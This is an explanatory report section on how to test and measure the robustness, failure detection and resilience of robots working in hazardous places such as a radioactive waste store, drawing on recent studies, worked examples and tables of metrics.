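Some evidence is encouraging. In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained models on increasingly severe disturbances in simulation, then retrained them on clean data. They applied the same procedure to a real robot arm, which had to put a cube on a plate and a carrot in a bowl. Under three kinds of image disturbance, the arm succeeded in 42 of 60 attempts, compared with 29 of 60 without this training. But each task was tried only ten times per condition, and the disturbances were still colour changes, rotation and noise, not dust or smoke. Success with the cube under normal conditions fell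 from eight in ten to six in ten, which could be chance or an effect of the training.

In the study's simulations, the training raised the success rate of the older model OpenVLA from 47% to 51% under the kinds of image disturbance it included. Under kinds that the researchers had held back, the rate stayed at 69%. If robustness does not transfer from one kind of artificial noise to another, there is little reason to expect it to transfer to real smoke.

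The strength of a disturbance matters as much as its type. After the same training, OpenVLA succeeded 65% of the time under "Gaussian noise" in one of the study's tests and 1% of the time in another, presumably because the noise in the second was much stronger. A supplier could cite either result and truthfully say that the robot had been tested against image noise. Of these disturbances, salt-and-pepper noise, which scatters black and white dots over the image, is perhaps the most like radiation specks. It reduced the original OpenVLA's success rate from 70% to 48%, but OpenVLA-OFT's only from 97% to 95%. Nobody can tell which of these results applies near a given source without knowing how many specks the source would cause.

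The SubT-MRS contest allows a more direct comparison, because the same software ran on real and simulated recordings. The Samsung entry was the most accurate camera method overall in both, but the simulation greatly understated its average error, at 0.10 metres compared with 0.77 in the real recordings. For lidar, the simulation overstated the errors. In the real places with few features, one entry had an error of 0.31 metres, close to the winner's 0.27, but in simulation its error averaged 13.4 metres, compared with 0.87 for the winner. Zhao and colleagues attribute the large lidar errors to the simulation's abrupt, random movements, which real vehicles rarely make.

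Synthetic tests are therefore more useful for finding weaknesses than for setting limits. For the drum store, engineers could use artificial haze to estimate where the detector starts to miss rusty drums, then run trials in real dust on both sides of that point. If the real and artificial results agree, engineers can use artificial haze to test the densities between those of the real trials. If the detector finds 84 of 100 rusty drums in artificial haze but only 60 in real dust of the same measured visibility, the limit in the contract should be based on the real-dust trials.

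## Recognising unfamiliar conditions and responding to them

Robustness tests vary an anticipated disturbance, such as dust. Suppose instead that a shelf in the drum store collapses and leaves three drums lying on their sides. The air is clear and the lamps are on, so the robot takes sharp pictures and a better camera would not help. But the developers trained its rust detector only on upright drums, and its planner has no rule for a drum that might roll. Such conditions are called unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution.

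Software can identify every object correctly and still misjudge the scene. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a car whose display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car, because a truck was carrying real traffic lights that were switched off. Researchers call an unfamiliar combination of familiar objects a semantic anomaly. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) gives an example for the four-legged robot ANYmal, in which a person and a ladder are each harmless but a person on a ladder is a hazard.

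### Why a network's own confidence is a poor warning

Most classifiers report a probability with each answer, and a low probability might seem a natural warning. A network that chooses between "rusty" and "sound" computes a score for each, takes the difference z, and converts it into a probability:

p(rusty) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 6 gives 99.8%. The formula only measures how far the picture lies on the rusty side of the boundary, without comparing it with the training data, and an orange tarpaulin might lie further past the boundary than real rust.

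*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves that ReLU networks, a very common type, can become arbitrarily confident on inputs far from their training data. These networks are built from straight-line pieces, and far enough out in any given direction only one piece remains, so z, the score from which confidence is calculated, typically keeps growing with distance. The proof relies on inputs that can grow without limit, but a camera's pixels have a maximum brightness, so it does not show how often real photographs cause this overconfidence.

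*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) found that confidence still separates familiar from unfamiliar images better than chance, but called it misleading "when viewed in isolation". *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) argues more favourably that deep networks tend to filter out features irrelevant to their task, so many unfamiliar images receive low confidence. In one example, a network trained on handwritten digits reliably gave low confidence for pictures of clothes. Fallen drums are harder to detect this way because they share most of their features with upright ones.

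The evidence is worse for robots that act. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on predicting the failures of vision-language-action models, tested four warning scores based on a model's own output probabilities. It measured each by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher warning score than a randomly chosen successful one. On a real robot arm doing tasks the researchers had held back, the four scores got between 46% and 54%, where random guessing would get 50%. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found these models systematically overconfident in some dimensions of movement and underconfident in others. Averaging the confidence over several rewordings of the same instruction reduced the error, but all the estimates still came from a single model.

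### Distance from the training data

A more direct method compares each new picture with the training pictures. The comparison uses the network's internal features, the list of numbers that it computes just before its answer. Engineers run the training data through the network once and record the mean μ of the features and their covariance Σ, which describes how much they vary and how they vary together. For a new picture with features f, the monitor computes the squared Mahalanobis distance:

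d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Suppose two unrelated features have means of 5 and 1 and standard deviations of 2 and 0.1, respectively. In a picture of the collapsed shelf, their values are 8 and 1.5. The first value is 1.5 standard deviations from its mean and the second is 5, so d² is 1.5² + 5² = 27.25. An ordinary distance would give more weight to the first feature, although the second is the unusual one.

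*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) adapted this method to vision-language-action models. Its monitor computes a distance for each movement in the robot's current plan and uses the largest. The monitor and a second check together added 1% to 2% to the computing time. The monitor requires the data the supplier used to fine-tune the model, which a buyer may not be able to get.

The main weakness of monitors that detect unfamiliar situations is that such situations are often harmless. Agia had two simulated robots close boxes of unfamiliar sizes, and they succeeded in 41% of runs. Three monitors based on feature distance raised an alarm in all the successful runs. In the drum store, a freshly painted floor could cause similar false alarms. These monitors can also miss failures, because a robot can drop a familiar object in a familiar place. *VLAConf* (2026) therefore separates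 how close a situation is to successful demonstrations from how likely the robot is to succeed, which it estimates from the outcomes of earlier runs.

### Disagreement among several models

Another method is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points. Training pushes them towards the same answers on familiar pictures but constrains them much less on unfamiliar ones. If five rust detectors give probabilities of 0.91, 0.88, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.89, the picture is probably familiar. If they give 0.95, 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 and 0.60, the spread matters more than the average of 0.51. The monitor raises an alarm when the variance exceeds a threshold.

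Five networks need roughly five times the computing power of one, which is a problem on a small robot. They can also all make the same mistake. If none of the training photographs showed a drum on its side, all five networks may misidentify it in the same way.

A variant that needs less computation samples several possible movements from a single model and measures how much they differ. In *SAFE*'s simulations, this worked clearly better than using the model's output probabilities, with an average AUC of about 71% on held-out tasks. But drawing ten samples instead of one made one model 1.5 times slower and another 2.2 times slower, and this delay means the robot arm acts on older images.

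### Consistency of planned actions

Many learned policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again. Successive plans overlap in time, so a monitor can compare them. Suppose an arm's first plan puts the gripper at 20 cm after two seconds and 30 cm after three. If a new plan made one second later puts it at 21 and 31 cm at those same moments, the plans differ by 1 cm. If the new plan instead puts it at 5 and 12 cm, they differ by 16.5 cm on average, and the policy may be jumping between incompatible plans.

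A single large change from one plan to the next can be harmless, for example if the policy switches from passing an obstacle on the left to passing it on the right. Agia therefore samples many plans at each step, measures the statistical distance between consecutive sets, and adds up the distances over the run. Seligmann and colleagues use one plan at each step, divide the difference between consecutive plans by the speed of the movement, and smooth the result over time, so that only persistent disagreement sets off the alarm.

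This method misses a robot that is consistently wrong. An arm that puts a container on the wrong shelf, or one that has frozen, can still have consistent plans. Seligmann and colleagues combine action consistency with feature distance, but warn that even this combination can miss a policy that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

### A second model that reasons about the scene

A monitor needs some representation of the task to catch such failures. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, software turns the camera image into a written description, and a language model searches it for anything that could mislead the robot. Agia gives a vision-language model the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and asks whether the robot is still on track to complete the task.

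When Agia gave the model GPT-4o only a single image, it classified every run as a failure, including the successful ones. With video, it raised false alarms in only 9% of successful runs.

Speed was the main drawback, since GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond. A robot moving at half a metre per second would travel seven metres in that time. Newer models may respond faster, but a robot deep in a mine or under water may be unable to connect to a remote model. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) uses a fast detector to compare each observation with the robot's normal experience. Only if something looks unusual does a slower model assess the consequences and decide whether to intervene. If the detector wrongly classes a scene as normal, the slower model never examines it.

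### Detection rates and warning times

Agia's monitor, Sentinel, runs the action-consistency check and the vision-language model in parallel and raises an alarm if either detects a problem. The table gives results for a real mobile robot pushing a chair and for the simulated box-closing task. Detection time is measured from the start of the attempt and, in the box-closing task, covers only boxes of unfamiliar size.

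| Task | Monitor | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs | Mean detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real chair | Action consistency | 80% | 10% | 9.8 s |
| Real chair | Vision-language model | 90% | 0% | 12.9 s |
| Real chair | Sentinel (both) | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s |
| Simulated box | Action consistency | 99% | 6% | 14.7 s |
| Simulated box | Vision-language model | 77% | 9% | 21.0 s |
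| Simulated box | Sentinel (both) | 100% | 13% | 14.3 s |

The two checks complement each other. In simulated tests where the robots mostly failed by making no progress, checking action consistency alone caught 44% of failures. Using both checks caught 93% but raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. The real-world test had only ten failures and ten successes, so detecting all ten failures is compatible with a true detection rate of 72%. Sentinel also detects failures as they happen rather than predicting them.

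*SAFE* presents a detector designed to give earlier warnings. The detector is a small network that learns from both successful and failed runs to turn a vision-language-action model's internal features into a failure score. The researchers tested it on a Franka robot arm with 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, using 30 successes and 30 failures for each. They held back three tasks at a time from training. The AUC was 87% on familiar tasks and 64% on the held-back ones, where it was still better than any alternative they tried.

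In one simulation, the detector predicted 40% of the failures after the first time step, presumably because it had recognised a difficult task or starting position. In two failures on the real arm, though, the alarm came only after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. An alarm that late can still save time, but it would not prevent a robot from dropping a container of waste.

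In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a similar detector only on the part of each failed run before things went wrong. They measured the share of failures it caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. Random alarms at the start of a run would score 20%. In simulation, the detector scored 39% on kinds of movement missing from its training data, compared with 30% for a version of the *SAFE* detector. On a real robot, it scored 48% on familiar tasks but 26% on unfamiliar ones, not far above chance.

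### Setting the alarm threshold

Engineers also have to decide how high a warning score must be to set off the alarm. Conformal calibration derives this threshold from past successful runs and an acceptable false-alarm rate α. The engineers record the highest score in each of n successful runs and sort these values from lowest to highest. The threshold is the value in position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

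With 19 runs and a false-alarm rate of 5%, k is 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the highest and causing a false alarm. Agia used ten runs to calibrate the monitor for the real robot, which can guarantee a rate of 1 in 11 at best, or about 9%.

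This kind of conformal calibration limits false alarms for any detector, however poor, but does not guarantee that the detector will catch failures. A detector that produced random numbers would also meet the 5% false-alarm target, but it would miss about 95% of failures.

It also assumes that the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Unfamiliar conditions violate this assumption. If the fallen drums raise the warning scores even in successful rounds, far more than 5% of those rounds will set off an alarm. If they lower the scores, more failures may go unnoticed. When *SAFE* applied thresholds from familiar tasks to held-back tasks, the false-alarm rate stayed near its target in two of five test settings and exceeded it in the other three.

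Podolinsky and colleagues' method sets a threshold only if the calibration data support both a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum rate of early detection. It set none in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated experiments, depending on the target. In the remaining experiments, both limits always held on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of these experiments, compared with at most 21% for standard methods. This comparison gives the new method an advantage, because the standard methods had to set a threshold in all 14 experiments. Still, it is useful for a buyer to learn before deployment that the evidence is too weak to support a threshold.

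Another remedy is to make the calibration data more varied. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added runs with extra objects, changed backgrounds and reworded instructions to both training and calibration. On a real arm controlled by the model π0, this raised the F₁ score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures detected, from 0.41 to 0.54. But an alarm that went off in every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half the runs failed. With another model, π0-FAST, the method beat such an alarm by 0.81 to 0.77. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee and may still fail under changes that the added runs do not cover.

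### Why most alarms can be false

When unfamiliar conditions are rare, most of the alarms from even a good monitor are false. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 short time windows, of which 1% are unfamiliar. If it detects 95% of the unfamiliar windows and raises a false alarm in 5% of the familiar ones, it produces 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

| | Windows | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 |
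| Familiar | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 590 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are right, or 16%. Podolinsky and colleagues give the general formula, which follows from Bayes' rule. If π is the share of cases that are unfamiliar, then

share of alarms that are right = π × detection rate / [π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate]

In *SAFE*'s tests on the real arm, half of the runs were failures. With that mix, 95% of the alarms from a monitor with the same two error rates would be correct. A supplier could therefore quote 95% from a laboratory test, even though five in six of the monitor's alarms at the drum store would be false.

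If each window lasts one second, the monitor raises a false alarm about every 20 seconds, and operators would soon ignore it. If the false-alarm rate were lowered to 1%, about half of the alarms would be correct. Requiring two alarms in a row instead would raise the share of correct alarms to 78%, if errors in neighbouring windows were independent. But a stain on the floor stays in view for many seconds and would probably cause a false alarm in each window.

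The unit of the false-alarm rate also matters. A one-hour round contains 3,600 one-second windows, so keeping false alarms to 5% of rounds would require a rate of about 0.0014% per window, again assuming independence. Agia and *SAFE* avoid this conversion by calibrating on whole runs. A buyer should check whether a quoted 5% applies to each second or to the whole mission.

### Choosing a response

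When only one alarm in six is right, each is worth a response, but rarely one that takes much time or effort. If an operator spent two minutes on each of the 590 alarms, checking less than three hours of driving would take nearly 20 hours. A sensible first response is for the robot to slow down and take another picture from a different angle. Slowing down also gives a second model time to run.

If the second check confirms the problem, the robot can ask a person. This works if the communication link is good and the operator has time to look. In *Sensing Anomalies as Potential Hazards* (2021), a planetary rover can stop in front of odd-looking ground and wait for instructions, but a drone inspecting aqueduct tunnels may fly several kilometres without contact with its operators, so its software has to choose between going on and turning back.

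The robot can also switch to a simpler controller. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a possible fallback, along with reduced autonomy and confinement to a smaller area. The drum-store robot could stop using its learned detector and follow its recorded path back to the dock by lidar. That would be reasonable if the detector were the problem, but dangerous if a fallen drum blocked the path and the simpler controller did not check for obstacles.

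Stopping is often the default response to unfamiliar conditions, but it can be the wrong choice even when the stop works perfectly. Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, connected a novelty detector to the brakes of a Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot. Its emergency stops succeeded in 87.5% of tests on a braking course.

In a radiation field, a stationary robot keeps accumulating dose. If its electronics can withstand 50 sieverts, waiting half an hour for an operator uses up a tenth of that limit at 10 sieverts per hour, but only a thousandth at the end of the aisle, where the rate might be 0.1 sieverts per hour. The robot should therefore usually retreat before waiting, unless the way back is the unfamiliar part. A robot that stops in the only aisle could also cost more to recover.

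An underwater vehicle drifts with the current when its thrusters are switched off. A current of half a metre per second would carry it 30 metres in a minute, possibly into the structure it was inspecting. Holding position takes battery power and a working position estimate, and the estimate may be what has failed. Surfacing is a good alternative in open water but not inside a flooded building.

*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022) argues that designers have to plan the monitor and the fallback together. Its example is a drone that lands when its object detector becomes unreliable, which creates a new hazard if a busy road is below. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* proposes identifying suitable landing sites in advance, such as empty flat roofs, and ruling out any that have become unsafe, such as a roof on fire.

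The type of failure can also guide the response. The detector by Podolinsky and colleagues estimates which of ten types is coming, such as a bad grasp or a lack of progress. Because its top prediction is often wrong, they suggest preparing for the most dangerous of the three most likely types. The robot might retry after a missed grasp, but its arm should hold still if a container is about to fall. They demonstrated corrections in a few examples but did not measure how often corrections work.

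### Testing for surprises that nobody planned

Testers cannot list every surprise, but they can test the robot in conditions that its developers did not know about in advance. The simplest way is to hold back some conditions from training and calibration. For the drum store, engineers could develop the robot in four stores and test it in a fifth. They could then repeat this with each store in turn, retraining the detector and resetting the threshold every time. Shuffling photographs from all five stores into a training set and a test set would not test the robot on an unfamiliar store, because the same walls and drums would appear in both sets.

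Podolinsky and colleagues hold back conditions from training in three grades. The mildest is a new task of a familiar kind, the next is a new combination of familiar elements, and the hardest is a type of movement missing from the training data. Comparing results across the grades shows how quickly a monitor gets worse as conditions become less familiar. In the drum store, the grades might be a new aisle, familiar drums stacked in a new way, and a collapsed shelf.

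As with unseen objects, the number of held-back sites matters more than the number of runs. A robot that copes with all ten of ten randomly chosen sites could still fail at up to 26% of similar sites, at 95% confidence. A held-back site is also no longer an independent test once developers have used its results to adjust the robot.

Red-teaming, in which one group looks for ways to make another group's system fail, can add scenarios that no existing site contains. In *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*, Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues (2025) had a scripted chatbot question the assumptions in a robot's model of its surroundings. ChatGPT suggested additions, and a person chose which to pursue. The researchers applied this method to eight settings, including a lunar habitat. For a team of robots on Mars, they tested each version of the model on 200 random planning tasks, and the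 improvement levelled off at around the sixth round of questions.

The list of hazards may be incomplete despite that levelling-off, because the same chatbot and language model may have reached the limit of what they could generate. Sheetz and colleagues say that their procedure does not solve the problem of unknown unknowns. A red team for the drum store should therefore include people who did not build the robot, such as store workers who have seen shelves give way. It should also stage the best scenarios physically, with empty drums. Zheng and colleagues warn that language models can propose physically impossible scenes, and suggest measuring coverage by the objects, spatial relations and movements that the tests include.

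Staged field trials can reveal problems that nobody imagined. The robot might begin in a mock-up, move to an aisle of empty drums from which a person can fetch it, and enter the real store last. At first, the monitor can run without control over the robot while an operator drives. This shows how many false alarms it raises under the store's real mix of conditions, which a laboratory test with many deliberate failures cannot show.

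Operators can also use the log of these trials to estimate roughly how likely the next round is to bring a new kind of event. Under a method devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, this chance is about the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If the operators file each of 200 rounds under its main unusual event, or under "nothing unusual", and five kinds of event have occurred only once, the chance is about 5 in 200, or 2.5%. The estimate applies only while the store stays much the same, and it does not indicate how dangerous the new event would be.

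## Measuring resilience as loss and recovery over time

When thick dust blocked the drum-store robot's lidar, the robot stood still for four minutes, backed out of the aisle and eventually docked with all 200 pictures. A robustness test would only show how thick the dust had to be to stop it. To measure its resilience, an assessor has to keep recording after the robot stops and find out how much work it loses, how long it takes to recover and what level of performance it returns to.

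### The performance curve

Assessors usually plot the robot's performance against time. Many papers call this graph a resilience curve, but *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) recommends the name "performance curve" because the vertical axis shows performance, not resilience.

Four numbers summarise a simple performance curve: the level before the disruption, the depth of the fall, the time to recover and the final level. In *Structural robustness and vulnerability of networks*, Schwarze, Jiang and colleagues (2024) judge robustness by how small the fall is and resilience by how quickly performance recovers completely. They set resilience to zero if performance does not return to its old level within the observed time.

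The total loss is the area between the actual performance curve and the curve without a disruption, so it combines depth and duration. The idea comes from earthquake engineering. *A Novel Approach to Climate Resilience of Infrastructure Networks* (2022) explains that Bruneau and colleagues added up the lost service from the event to full recovery. If performance drops at once and climbs back in a straight line, the area is a triangle, which engineers often call the "resilience triangle".

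### Two robots with the same score

Dividing the achieved output by the planned output gives an index that normally lies between 0 and 1:

R = ∫ P(t) dt / ∫ P_R(t) dt

Here P(t) is the actual performance and P_R(t) is the performance expected without a disruption. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena, 2026) uses this index alongside the lost area.

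Suppose two robots each have to inspect 10 drums an hour for six hours, and a disruption hits both after two hours. Robot A falls to 4 drums an hour, stays there for one hour and then climbs steadily back to 10 over the next two. Robot B falls only to 7 drums an hour but stays there until the end. (The robots and numbers are invented.)

Robot A falls 6 drums short of the plan during its worst hour and another 6 short during the climb, when it averages 3 drums an hour below plan. Robot B falls 3 drums an hour short for four hours. Both miss 12 of the planned 60 drums, so both score 48/60 = 0.80.

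| Measure | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Drums per hour before the disruption | 10 | 10 |
| Lowest drums per hour | 4 | 7 |
| Time to full recovery | 3 hours | Not within the mission |
| Final drums per hour | 10 | 7 |
| Drums lost | 12 | 12 |
| Index over six hours | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Robot B resisted the disruption better, but only robot A recovered. The index does not show this difference, which matters a great deal if the store needs the robot again the next day.

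Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie (2025) warn of the same problem in *RESMETRIC* and present a software tool that reports the parts separately. Two of its measures concern the final level. One divides the level after the disruption by the level before it, which gives 1.0 for robot A and 0.7 for robot B. The other divides the regained performance by the lost performance, which gives 1 for robot A and 0 for robot B, because robot B regained none of what it had lost.

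The tool can also multiply several measures into one score, but Koenig and colleagues caution that this weights them implicitly. One factor in the score is the steepness of the recovery divided by the steepness of the fall. Robot A's performance falls suddenly, so the fall's apparent steepness depends on the time between readings. With a reading every ten minutes instead of every minute, the fall looks a tenth as steep and this factor becomes ten times as large, even though the robot's behaviour is the same.

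Assessors need to estimate expected performance as carefully as they measure actual performance. In a simulator, they can run the same task with and without a disturbance and compare the results. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) does this for AI agents that relieve congestion on a power grid, using the area between the agent's reward curves from the two runs. In a real store, the same round never occurs twice, so the assessor has to rely on a plan or on earlier rounds. If robot A always slows to 8 drums an hour in a narrow aisle, an assessor using a plan of 10 would count some of its normal behaviour as damage.

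### How the window changes the ranking

The two robots score the same only because the assessor stopped counting after six hours. The table shows other cutoff times, with the planned rate unchanged.

| Window | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Start to hour 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Hour 2 to hour 5 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Start to hour 6 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Start to hour 10 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

Robot B has the higher index over short windows because they contain most of robot A's fall in speed and little or none of its time back at full speed. Robot A has the higher index over long windows, provided that nothing else goes wrong. Adding undisturbed hours raises any robot's index, so if robot A worked for 20 hours with the same single disruption, its index would be 0.94.

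Strzoda and colleagues start the window at the disruption and end it at complete restoration. This excludes the undisturbed hours, but robot B never fully recovers, so it has no score. The rule can also give a higher score to a slower recovery. If robot A took four hours instead of two to return from its lowest rate to its full rate, it would lose 18 drums instead of 12, but its index would rise from 0.60 to 0.64, because the window would contain more hours of mild loss for each hour at the lowest rate. A fixed window avoids this. For a waste store, a natural choice is the time until the next round is due, and the assessor should set it before the test.

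Measuring resilience this way also requires deciding where each stage of the curve begins. Strzoda and colleagues point out that when the boundaries are drawn by hand, the results depend on the analyst, so they trained software to find them. They trained it on 365 simulated failures of wireless networks, then tested it on 92 other such failures and on 270 simulated weather disruptions at an airport.

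On the networks, the best models had F₁ scores of 98% or more for normal operation and the degraded stage, but only 74% for the recovery stage, which they mostly mistook for continuing degradation. The error in the overall index was nevertheless below 1% for the networks and between about 2% and 10% for the airport. This makes sense because the index covers both stages and doesn't depend on where one ends and the other begins. A contract that limits the time until recovery begins needs a more precise rule for identifying that point, such as "three drums in a row at the normal rate".

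### The minimum acceptable level

The buyer's minimum also affects the comparison. If the store needs at least 6 drums an hour, robot A is below the minimum for an hour and 40 minutes. Robot B never falls below it, so robot B has been robust and does not need to recover. If the store needs at least 8 drums an hour, robot A is below the minimum for two hours and 20 minutes, while robot B is below it for the rest of the mission and has failed to recover.

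Koenig and colleagues' tool reports this time below a threshold. This time is often more useful than the index because an operator can compare it with a real time limit, such as how long a leak may go unnoticed.

However, the rate has to count only correct work. If a robot photographs 10 drums an hour but files half the pictures under the wrong numbers, the number of drums per hour would not fall. An assessor who plots that number therefore also needs to check the results, or the curve may not show the worst disruptions.

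### When the data cannot separate robustness from resilience

Schwarze and colleagues give the example of a power grid that someone checks once a day. If the checks almost never find a blackout, the grid may be robust, or it may be resilient but not robust, with many blackouts a day that last only seconds.

The drum store has the same problem if it records only when each round ends. A robot that docks 25 minutes late with all its pictures may have stopped once and recovered, or driven slowly through the whole round. A reading every few seconds would show which happened. Timing a recovery to the nearest minute requires a reading at least once a minute.

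Even a detailed log of output may not show why performance changed. Robot B may have worked at a steady 7 drums an hour because dust had degraded its performance and it carried on without adapting, or because one lamp had failed and it had switched to slower, closer inspection. Such an adaptation also counts as resilience if the new level is acceptable, so an assessor who requires a full return to 10 drums an hour would wrongly give the robot no credit for adapting. The log should therefore record changes of mode as well as output.

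Schwarze and colleagues also give an example from plant biology that suggests a further test. A plant may grow well under many kinds of constant light but badly when the light keeps changing. Similarly, a robot could work in clear air and in thin dust but lose track of its position whenever it passes from one to the other, which tests at constant dust levels would not reveal.

### One curve describes one event

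A performance curve shows how one robot dealt with one disruption. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) argues that curves from several different disruptions reveal more about a system's general capacity to cope. *A Novel Approach to Climate Resilience of Infrastructure Networks* likewise averages the loss over many simulated failures and considers how the losses are distributed.

The distribution matters because an average curve may match no real event. If five of ten robots recover fully and the other five never move again, the average settles at half the normal rate, just as it would if every robot recovered halfway.

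A better summary is the share of disruptions after which the robot regains a minimum level of performance by a deadline. Schwarze and colleagues treat this share as a form of reliability, and the methods for reliability tests apply to it. To demonstrate with 95% confidence that the robot recovers in time from at least 95% of disruptions, a tester needs 59 independent disruptions without a failure. Few teams will run that many disruption tests, so claims about recovery usually have much weaker statistical support than claims about normal operation.

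### Recovery cost in simulated homes

A success rate, like an averaged index, can hide differences in performance. One robot may carry a cup straight to the table while another drops it twice, searches the wrong room and replans five times, yet both count as successes. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (August 2026) measures such differences for AI agents that control a simulated household robot. The study tested ten control methods on 400 tasks, such as finding and moving objects, with disturbances to the robot's physical state, the objects and the instructions. Its measures cover three of Woods's four senses of resilience, but not sustained adaptability, which is harder to observe during a task.

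Recovery cost measures the extra effort between the moment a run goes off course and the moment it is acceptable again. The software compares each step with undisturbed runs at the same stage of the same kind of task. It looks for three kinds of excess: planning and perception, movement and retries, and lost progress or added risk. It expresses each as a Mahalanobis distance, the measure that some novelty detectors use, and combines the three distances into one intensity g by taking the root of their mean square. The cost is then

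C = (1/W) × Σ (duration of step / normal duration) × g

where W is the normal amount of work left when the disruption began. Suppose recovery takes five steps, each twice as long as normal, and the three distances are 5, 1 and 1 at every step. The intensity is √(27/3) = 3. With 10 units of work left, the cost is 5 × 2 × 3 / 10 = 3. If the same trouble occurred with only 2 units left, the cost would be 15. The timing of a disruption can therefore change the cost as much as the quality of the recovery does, and a fair comparison has to disturb every robot at the same points.

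Stability, written β, measures how much a small change, such as a reworded instruction, disrupts the course of a run. Each run receives a score for how erratically it progresses, based partly on a language model's judgment. β is the largest ratio found between the change in this score and the size of the disturbance, so a lower β is better. Testing more disturbances can raise this maximum but never lower it, so two values of β are comparable only if they come from the same set of disturbances.

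Stress capacity is the highest severity, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which the agent still performs acceptably. At each severity, the researchers compare the agent's progress, completion, recovery cost, stability and safety violations with required levels. Each comparison gives a ratio, and a ratio of 1 means the agent just meets the requirement. The researchers count performance as acceptable if the average of the worst few ratios is at least 1.

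An agent can pass on this average while breaking the safety requirement. If its worst ratios are 0.8 for safety and 1.3 for progress, the average is 1.05 and it passes. The researchers also define a stricter check for single runs, which uses only the worst ratio. That check suits a nuclear site better, because fast progress there cannot make up for a punctured drum.

| Method | Recovery cost | Instability (β) | Stress capacity | Success rate |
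|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 6.5 | 0.239 | 0.50 | 38.5% |
| CoPAL | 11.9 | 0.302 | 0.85 | 55.8% |
| AgentEvolver | 19.2 | 0.264 | 0.21 | 48.8% |
| CLARE | 21.6 | 0.344 | 0.72 | 28.4% |
| Baseline | 25.0 | 0.200 | 0.79 | 53.0% |
| SMART-LLM | 28.2 | 0.339 | 0.40 | 55.7% |
| CycleVLA | 35.5 | 0.400 | 0.72 | 22.2% |
| SayCan | 38.5 | 0.283 | 0.78 | 57.0% |
| InnerMono | 43.5 | 0.149 | 0.53 | 49.5% |
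| Reflexion | 57.3 | 0.299 | 0.66 | 56.3% |

Reflexion and CoPAL succeed about equally often, but Reflexion's recovery cost is 4.8 times as high. No method is best on every measure. InnerMono is the most stable but has a high recovery cost, while AgentEvolver has a fairly low recovery cost but tolerates the least stress.

A low recovery cost is not enough to recommend a method. ReAct has the lowest recovery cost but fails at more than 60% of tasks, and an agent that gives up early may put little effort into recovery. A method with a low recovery cost can also be slower. CoPAL took about 10% more simulation steps than Reflexion. In a radiation field, where the dose grows with time, those extra steps could matter more than the planning effort CoPAL saved.

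### Checking the recovery-cost figures

The ratio of 4.8 follows from the two costs, but other figures in the paper are less consistent. Disturbances raised the average recovery cost from 11.6 to 36.3, a difference of 24.7, while the abstract gives 25.2. The discrepancy is small and may come from rounding or a different selection of runs.

The baseline method's results are harder to reconcile. Its recovery cost is 25.0 in the comparison of ten methods, but 59.1, 51.0 and 36.7 in three later experiments that use it as a starting point. Its β also rises, from 0.20 to nearly 0.7. Different tasks or settings could explain the changes, but if one method's recovery cost can more than double between experiments, the figure has little meaning outside the comparison it came from. The large gap between Reflexion and CoPAL is more convincing than the smaller one between, say, CLARE and the baseline.

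Those later experiments tried to improve one property at a time, and each improvement made another measure worse. Giving the planner hints about stale object locations and repeated failures cut the recovery cost from 59.1 to 33.7, but the completion score fell from 0.89 to 0.82. A running record of finished and pending subtasks made individual steps more stable but hardly changed β, and completion fell from 0.90 to 0.75. A monitor that interrupted fruitless waiting under high stress raised completion from 0.83 to 0.92, but the recovery cost rose from 36.7 to 99.6. An agent that persists longer finishes more tasks, which is useful in a kitchen, but the extra time near a strong radiation source could destroy a robot's electronics.

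The researchers leave open whether such results carry over to physical robots. Simulated homes also do not show how a robot in a hazardous place recovers when dust covers its lens, a track jams in rubble or a motor fails from radiation. They do not show what happens when a failed attempt makes the next one harder, for example by spilling waste. The measures could still be useful on a real robot if its log includes planning time, retries and progress, and if there are enough undisturbed runs for comparison.

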